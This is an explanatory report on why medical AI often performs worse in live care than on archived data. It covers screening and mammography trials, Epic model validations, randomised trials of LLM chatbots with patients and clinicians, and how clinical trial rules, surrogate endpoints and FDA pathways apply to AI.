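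*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) reports a later prospective accuracy study of 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system graded images and recommended referrals during the patient's visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every image as a safeguard. Judged against a reference standard set by a separate group of specialists, the system was right about vision-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases and the regional specialists in 93.5%. The system had higher sensitivity (91.4% against 84.8%) and almost the same specificity (95.4% against 95.5%).

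So the system was about as accurate as specialists when used in working clinics. The study enrolled most of its patients before Beede and colleagues published their paper, so this result doesn't mean that the clinics had solved the problems the paper described. The programme referred 31.5% of patients because they had eye disease, poor sight or photographs the system could not grade. The accuracy figures don't show how many people travelled to a specialist only because of a bad photograph. The study also had no comparison group of clinics without the system, so it can't show whether the system reduced sight loss.

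### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel and removes them. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspected polyps on the live video. Trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

This is one of the few uses of medical AI with several randomised trials behind it, as Jana Fehr points out in *Evaluating the real-world impact & effectiveness of Health AI*. Many of those trials found large gains in the detection rate. But several studies of routine use, and pragmatic trials in which doctors worked much as they normally would, found small gains or none.

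Several explanations are plausible, and it isn't clear how much each contributes. Doctors in a trial can see the AI's boxes on the screen, so they know when it is on and may search more carefully. In everyday work they may get used to the boxes and ignore them. Doctors who already find most adenomas also have less room to improve. In studies of routine use that compare patients before and after a hospital bought the system, a change in staff or in the mix of patients could hide a real benefit.

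Even a real gain in the detection rate may matter little for health, because the rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients, and eight of the 30 have a large one. If the AI helps the doctor find one tiny adenoma in each of six more patients, the detection rate rises by a fifth, to 36%, but the number of patients with a large adenoma is still eight. Fehr adds that doctors who use the AI remove more polyps that could never have become cancer, and that the overall effect on patients' health remains uncertain.

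### The MASAI mammography trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Many countries are short of radiologists, and the great majority of women screened don't have cancer. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested whether software could pick out the examinations that need a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after her mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group saw the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could also see marks on suspicious areas.

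The interim analysis covered 80,033 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a reduction of 44.3%. A reduction of 45% could have been predicted before the trial, because the developer had designed the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would score 10, which means an average of 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2. The trial was needed to find out whether radiologists would miss more cancers with so many fewer readings. They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both.

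The software also sorted examinations about as well as it had on old data. In studies of archived mammograms, the same version had given the top score to 87% to 90% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening. In the trial it gave the top score to 85% of such cancers, even though only 7% of examinations got that score. The 85% may be slightly too high, because two radiologists who knew the score read each top-scoring examination, which made them more likely to find a cancer in those examinations than in others.

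The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

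The trial aimed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded, since the upper limit was an 18% increase. It was much too small to confirm the 12% reduction it observed. If the observed rates were the true ones, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many, to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% reduction as established.

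The archived studies had given reason to hope for fewer interval cancers. In those studies, 45% of interval cancers had received the top score on the mammogram taken before diagnosis. If radiologists in the trial had caught all such cancers, the ratio would have been about 0.55, well outside the confidence interval. Presumably many of these mammograms had a high score but no sign that a radiologist would act on.

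Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which is 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers, the same number as the group without AI, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%.

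It is harder to say what those extra cancers mean for women's health. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Radiologists with AI may have found some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. They may also have found some that would never have caused harm, and treating those only does damage. At the interim stage, the AI group had more cancers in situ (60 against 38), which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. However, Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports 270 early-stage invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the other group over the full trial, a difference that accounts for 53 of the 76 extra cases. Later screening rounds should help to separate the two explanations, because if the AI group's cancers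 were found earlier, fewer should turn up in that group next time.

All the radiologists worked at one centre and used one type of mammography machine, and most had years of experience. The results may not apply to places with less experienced radiologists.

### How typical are these results?

Tests of Epic's other prediction tools can show whether the first sepsis model was an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent tests of five of these tools.

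| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent tests | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care transfer or death | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

All five tools did worse in independent tests, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 0.15 or more. Some of the studies also covered unusual groups, such as cancer patients, for whom the tools may work less well than for hospital patients in general.

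Prospective testing itself does not seem to cause the drop. For the tool that predicts intensive care transfer or death, Patel and colleagues list six prospective results, with a median AUROC of 0.80, and nine retrospective ones, with a median of 0.78. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and patients differed, but it suggests that moving to a new hospital matters more than whether the cases are old or new.

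Most medical AI models are never tested in live care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 studies and prospective evidence in only three. Developers can choose which models to test further and have little reason to pick one they expect to fail, so the models with prospective results are probably better than average.

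Results from randomised trials are more favourable. Han and colleagues (2024) reviewed randomised trials of clinical AI and found that most reported a positive result on their primary endpoint. But the share of positive trials may overstate how often AI helps patients, for at least three reasons.

The first is publication bias. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, half of the tools work, and a trial of a working tool has an 80% chance of a significant result. About 41 trials will be positive, including one by luck. If the researchers publish all of these but only a third of the other 59, then 41 of the 61 published trials, or 67%, will be positive. These numbers are invented, but they show how selective publication could make most published trials positive even when most of the trials run were not.

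Trials at a single hospital are also a weak guide to results elsewhere. Patel and colleagues report that the first sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. A team working at only one of those hospitals could have concluded that the model was useless or fairly good. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, all of which a hospital can measure before it buys a model.

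Finally, many endpoints describe the process of care instead of its results, such as the detection rate in colonoscopy and the number of readings in MASAI. Reviews can blur the difference. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in real care, counts diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome alongside symptoms and deaths, so a trial could report a better clinical outcome even if no patient recovered sooner.

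### Do effects always shrink?

Performance tends to shrink, though this depends on what researchers measure. Models usually rank patients less accurately at a new hospital, but the second sepsis model and the Thai study show that this isn't inevitable. All four health systems had first tuned the sepsis model on their own patients, which may have helped, but Wong and colleagues had no untuned version to compare it with.

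The share of alerts that are correct is even less dependable. Only a small share of the second sepsis model's alerts were correct, even though its AUROC was as good as promised. Workload savings are much easier to predict when they result directly from the new procedure, as in MASAI, as long as staff follow it.

Studies of archived data measured accuracy, and readers inferred the health benefit from it. Because those studies never measured an effect on health, there was no measured effect that could shrink in live care. Of the results described here, MASAI's interval cancer rate comes closest to a health outcome. Even with more than 100,000 women in the trial, its confidence interval ranges from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

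## Why can an accurate model fail to help the person using it?

An accurate model helps only if it receives the facts it needs and the user believes its correct answers. Most tests skip both steps because researchers give the model a complete case and score its reply directly. When a user has to describe the case and decide whether to believe the reply, much of the accuracy can disappear. Software developers and laboratory novices can have the same problem, but the most detailed evidence comes from medicine.

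### Chatbots and the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the randomised trial of large language models (LLMs) mentioned earlier. The trial involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

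Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

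When given the full text of the scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who used their usual sources, did better than the participants who used a model. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), although this still implies that fewer than half of their answers included one.

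None of the three AI groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care, and about 43% of all answers were correct. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so matching their answers would have raised participants' accuracy by about 13 percentage points, compared with at least 60 for identifying conditions.

### Where the accuracy went

Some of the accuracy was lost before the model answered. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other explanations.

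The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one, which is about half the models' rate. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants named 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If participants had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% of their answers would have been correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at recognising the correct suggestions.

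The scoring may exaggerate this second loss. Participants gave short answers, and an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours longer answers.

Raman and colleagues split the loss roughly in half, as mentioned earlier, by changing one feature of the test at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when the models received a single message in a user's words instead of the doctors' text, to 64% when user and model had a conversation, and to 34% when the user gave the final answer. Conversation lowered accuracy more than wording did (19 points against 12), which is surprising because a conversation lets the model ask for missing information. However, the size of each drop depends on the order in which the features change.

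### Exam questions and simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts their results. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests, which they added after preregistering the trial.

The first used 236 questions about the scenarios' medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

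In the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It was given a scenario and told to act as someone with no medical knowledge, then consulted each of the three models, in 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did.

A simulation that is always too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find harder. If people scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another whenever simulated patients did, a line fitted to the two sets of scores would have a slope of 1. If the simulation carried no information, the slope would be 0. The slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care. Ten scenarios per model is too few for precise estimates, but even the upper limits of the margins of error are below 0.65.

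Simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

This was only one simulator with one prompt. A better simulator might forget symptoms and ask narrow questions, as people do, but its developers would need data from real users to know how often it should do so.

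### Has the gap narrowed?

The participants were not ill, and it is hard to say in which direction this biased the result. Sick people know their symptoms first-hand and have a reason to keep asking, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The participants had no training in using a chatbot for medical questions, but this is also true of most people who use one that way. The conditions were common, and a search engine works fairly well for those. A model might be more useful for rare diseases.

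A more obvious objection is that the models are old, since the trial ran in the autumn of 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this would necessarily help users. Their doubt seems reasonable for naming conditions, because the 2024 models already got 95% right by themselves and more medical knowledge could add little. To help users more, newer models would have to get better at asking questions and explaining their answers.

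Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct evidence on whether the gap has narrowed. There is some evidence that better interviewing reduces the first part of the loss. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit app users told a chatbot about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot, all built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, while the other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis.

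Some participants also reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. It was for 77.5% of those whose chatbot asked the standard questions that medical students learn, and for 72.1% of those whose chatbot chose its own questions. On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. But Breda and colleagues scored only the chatbot's list, so the study can't show whether users recognised the right diagnosis in it.

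Models don't necessarily interview patients unless someone tells them to. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of three models with four scripted patients. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient blamed vomiting on food poisoning and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. None of the models asked this patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

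A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of these conversations from 9 to 0. Even with it, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication straight away. This was a small demonstration with no human users and one run per combination, so the counts are rough.

In a blinded comparison reported in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people with health questions of their own rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary version of Gemini. This is evidence against a worry developers may have, that people who want an answer will dislike being questioned. The ratings don't show that the chatbot's answers were more accurate.

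### Doctors and medical students

Even professionals, who know which symptoms matter and can judge a diagnosis, gained little from an accurate model in some trials. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

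Bean and colleagues report a similar result from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which studied radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better with AI assistance than without it, and in both cases they did worse than the AI alone. Poor prompts can't explain this result, because the AI reads the image itself.

Physicians can benefit from the same model on a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies. The review cautions that the two trials differed in their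 tasks, scoring and other respects, so it isn't clear why only one showed a benefit.

Medical students gained far more in a trial that controlled what the model received. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students at a German university three written cases. Students with ChatGPT-4o ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for students with only conventional resources such as websites. The ChatGPT group had to enter a standard prompt and the complete case, and staff made them repeat the step if anything was missing. These requirements removed the first loss that Bean and colleagues had observed.

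| Study | Users | Measure | AI alone | People with AI | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public | Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Higher than with AI, but under 50% |
| Goh and colleagues | Physicians | Median diagnostic reasoning score | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| Roemer and colleagues | Medical students | Correct first diagnosis | 71.6% | 77.5% | 32.4% |

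The rheumatology trial favoured the AI group in some ways. Students in that group first answered each case without the model, so they had two attempts, and they spent longer on each case (505 seconds against 287). The cases came from a public teaching website and may have been in the model's training data, but this matters less when the question is whether students could use the model's answers. The bigger limitation is that the students could copy a complete case from the page, whereas in a clinic someone has to question and examine the patient first.

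### Advice at the right moment

In the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier, a tool called AI Consult automatically sends the patient's record to GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a section, so the clinician doesn't have to ask for advice. It then shows a green mark if there is no concern, a yellow one for optional advice or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge. An earlier version required clinicians to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

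Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain why the timing mattered. The clinic company, Penda Health, first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Slow replies caused a similar problem after the launch, until engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

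Even then, the tool had little effect until Penda coached clinicians to use it. At the start, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded warnings but didn't display them. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 13% reduction mentioned earlier comes from the weeks that followed. Because the coaching was aimed at clinicians who had the tool, the study can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the model. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study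 and took part in the analysis.

The follow-up trial added no such incentives. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the raw difference, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

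The result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Only about 2% of treatments failed, so even excellent advice could not have prevented many failures. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays.

Expert reviewers rated the AI group's records more highly, with 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But the reviewers judged care by reading notes that the tool had prompted clinicians to improve, and the trial found no difference in antibiotic use for fever or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The notes may therefore have improved more than the care did. Some patients may still have benefited a great deal. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

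### Trusting the model too much or too little

Roemer and colleagues counted cases of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Students erred by following the model's first suggestion in 8 of the 29 instances in which it was wrong, and by rejecting it in 8 of the 73 in which it was right.

Nearly all the wrong advice concerned one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. The share of students in the AI group with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5% before they used the model to 52.9% afterwards. The number who chose the juvenile disease rose from 1 to 13. The count of 8 presumably covers only those who gave up a correct answer. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

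The arthritis case also accounts for the students' lead over the model alone. The published percentages imply that on the other two cases combined, students with the model gave 61 correct answers out of 68, and the model alone gave 67. On the arthritis case, the students gave 18 out of 34 and the model gave 6. The students improved on the model only where their own knowledge was already better than its answers.

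To benefit from both, users have to know which situation they are in, and their own confidence may not be a reliable guide. Roemer and colleagues found that more confident students were more often right before using the model, but found no relationship between confidence and accuracy afterwards. The model's apparent confidence is no more reliable, though at least one of Bean's participants relied on it.

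In Kenya, clinicians relied on the model too little more often than too much. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings for Agweyu and colleagues and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts thought these decisions were justified in only 28.4% of cases. If clinicians had followed every warning, they would have acted on much more good advice, but also on about 40 unsafe or inappropriate warnings per 1,000. The same rule would have worked badly in the arthritis case, where the model's first suggestion was right only 18% of the time.

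## What does clinical research require before accepting a claim?

In most countries, a company can't sell a new drug until trials in people have shown that it works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although nearly all looked promising in the laboratory.

The trials come in four phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they randomly assign patients, often thousands of them, to either the new drug or a control, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators base their decision mainly on phase 3. Phase 4 covers studies after approval, when many more people take the drug, for longer and under less supervision.

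The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally expected two successful phase 3 trials. The usual 5% threshold for significance is split equally between apparent benefit and apparent harm, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance in two. Prasad and Makary, who helped to lead the FDA, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that the agency would now accept one trial plus supporting evidence in most cases. They argued that even four trials can mislead if the comparison group or the endpoint is poor. They are right that repeating a trial doesn't remove a bias in its design, but a second trial does protect against luck. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because more than half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence, according to Robert Califf, a former FDA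 commissioner quoted in Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026).

### What each rule prevents

If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Naming one primary endpoint in advance stops the researchers from choosing whichever outcome looks best. Preregistration lets outsiders check that they kept to that endpoint, and makes it harder to hide a failed trial.

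If doctors choose who gets a drug, they may pick patients who are likely to do well anyway. Randomisation prevents this by assigning patients by chance, which makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured. Blinding keeps patients and staff from knowing who got the drug, since patients who know they are on a new drug may report feeling better, and doctors may watch them more closely. Blinding doctors is often impossible with AI tools, because they can see whether the software is on, but the people who judge the outcomes can still be kept from knowing whether it was used.

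Trials also need enough patients, because small trials often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they detect. Detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% with 80% power takes about 3,200 patients per group. With 300 per group, the chance of a significant result is about 13%, and the observed drop would have to be more than 4 percentage points, over twice the true effect, to reach significance.

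Researchers can still get the wrong answer by leaving people out of the analysis. Imagine a useless drug with side effects that the sickest patients can't tolerate. The drug group and the comparison group each have 1,000 patients, and 100 die in each group. In the drug group, 200 of the sickest patients stop taking the drug, and 40 of them die. If researchers count only the 800 who kept taking it, they find 60 deaths, or 7.5%, compared with 10% in the other group, so the drug seems to prevent a quarter of deaths. Researchers avoid this error with an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop treatment. An AI trial would have the same problem if it counted only the doctors who followed the AI's advice.

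Someone has to watch for harm during a trial, but a company that sees early results could stop the trial when they happen to favor its drug. If researchers test the results of a useless drug five times as the data come in, with a 5% threshold each time, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. An independent committee therefore reviews the interim results under stopping rules fixed in advance.

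A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people will probably miss a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, so companies must keep reporting side effects after approval. A finite AI safety test can likewise miss a rare failure.

### Surrogate endpoints

Deaths and strokes can take years to accumulate, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is an outcome they can measure sooner and expect to predict them. Depending on the field, between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary endpoint, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*.

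The best-known failure concerns irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with more of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed several drugs that suppress these beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. The team first tried them on 2,309 patients and randomised the 1,727 in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats, so the drugs had already worked on the surrogate, the extra beats, in these patients.

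In April 1989, the trial's leaders stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or one extra death for every 21 patients treated (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Most of the excess came from irregular heart rhythms, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The trial's leaders stopped the third drug, moricizine, in August 1991, also because of excess deaths (Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). If researchers had counted only irregular heartbeats and not deaths, they would have reported that the drugs worked.

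Manyara and colleagues describe similar cases. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar in people with diabetes, but researchers later linked it to heart attacks and heart failure. In a trial for a blood cancer, venetoclax delayed the disease's progression, but more patients died. Other surrogates are much more reliable. In a meta-analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, treatments that lowered blood pressure more also prevented more strokes and deaths.

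In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for telling good surrogates from bad ones. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets them out as four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the outcome that people care about.
2. The treatment changes the surrogate.
3. The surrogate is related to the outcome.
4. The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Among patients with the same surrogate value, it makes no difference who had the treatment.

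The heart drugs failed the fourth condition. They reduced the extra beats, so if the beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, fewer patients would have died. The drugs must also have had a harmful effect.

Few surrogates could pass this test, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A more practical approach is to pool many randomised trials and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer surrogates in which only 23% had a strong correlation of this kind with survival (0.85 or more) and 52% had a weak one (0.7 or less).

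### A benchmark score as a surrogate

Suppose a health service replaces its chatbot's model with one that scores higher on medical exam questions, hoping that more users will identify their illness. In clinical terms, the treatment is the change of model, the surrogate is the exam score, and the outcome is the share of users who identify their illness correctly.

The second condition holds, because the score went up. The third is doubtful, because in the trial by Bean and colleagues, exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same models. The fourth is even harder to meet, since it requires two models with the same score to be equally useful. They won't be if one of them was trained on the questions, or if one produces better questions about users' symptoms. The same model can also have different effects in different settings. In Kenya, clinicians left far fewer warnings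 unresolved after coaching, although the coaching could not have changed the model's score on any benchmark.

Checking the first condition requires measuring the outcome, so a surrogate can replace later trials only after earlier trials have validated it. Benchmarks are harder to validate than clinical surrogates. One trial can relate thousands of patients' blood pressure readings to their outcomes, but a benchmark score belongs to a model, so researchers would need user trials of many models to estimate the relationship, and Bean and colleagues tested only three.

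Benchmarks predict an outcome better when it closely resembles the test. In the study by Recht and colleagues, models with higher scores on the original ImageNet test were generally also more accurate on new photographs, but such scores provide little evidence about whether anyone benefits from the answers. The relationship between scores and outcomes may also change when developers train models differently, just as a surrogate that works for one class of drug can fail for another.

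### Rating the evidence with GRADE

Doctors rarely rely on one trial, so people who write reviews and treatment guidelines need a way to rate all the evidence on a question. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately, as high, moderate, low or very low.

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high certainty rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious design flaws, if their results disagree or are imprecise, if researchers seem to have left unfavourable results unpublished, or if the evidence is indirect, for example because it comes from different patients or measures a surrogate outcome. They can raise the rating of observational studies, most often because the effect is very large.

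The same trial can therefore provide strong evidence for one outcome and weaker evidence for another. MASAI gave a precise estimate of how much AI reduced mammogram readings. Its confidence interval for interval cancers was wide, so reviewers would probably lower the rating for that outcome for imprecision. They might lower the rating for AI in colonoscopy once because routine use showed smaller gains than trials, and again if the question was about cancer deaths and the trials had measured only detected adenomas. GRADE has no category for benchmark scores, but they would be very indirect evidence about patients' health.

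### Reporting rules for clinical AI

Researchers have adapted medicine's reporting guidelines for AI, so that readers can tell what a study actually did.

| Guideline | Year | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building and validating a prediction model, often on archived data |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Measuring a system's diagnostic accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use by clinicians in live care |
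| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Writing the protocol of a trial |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Reporting the results of a trial |

The two trial guidelines call for details that a drug trial doesn't need, such as the version of the software and how staff selected its inputs and handled unusable ones. If a report on the Thai eye clinics followed these guidelines, it would explain what happened to patients whose photographs were too blurred to grade. DECIDE-AI focuses on safety and on how people work with the system, both of which researchers should understand before they pay for a large trial.

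These rules govern what researchers disclose, so a study can follow them and still be weak. For example, a small retrospective study can comply fully with TRIPOD+AI without showing that a model works outside the setting where it was tested.

### What the FDA requires of AI devices

Most medical AI reaches American hospitals without the kind of trial a drug needs. Under the FDA's main route for devices, 510(k), a company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That older product may have had little testing. Devices with no equivalent take a stricter route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices generally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

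Wu, Wu and Daneshjou (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. They found only retrospective evaluations for 126 of the devices and no prospective studies for any of the 54 high-risk ones, according to the American Hospital Association's *Study Finds New Commercial AI Devices Often Lack Key Performance Data*.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists 691 devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k) and three through premarket approval. Published summaries mentioned prospective data for only 53 devices (8%) and a randomised trial for six. More than half of the summaries did not report how the company had collected its data, so the true numbers may be higher.

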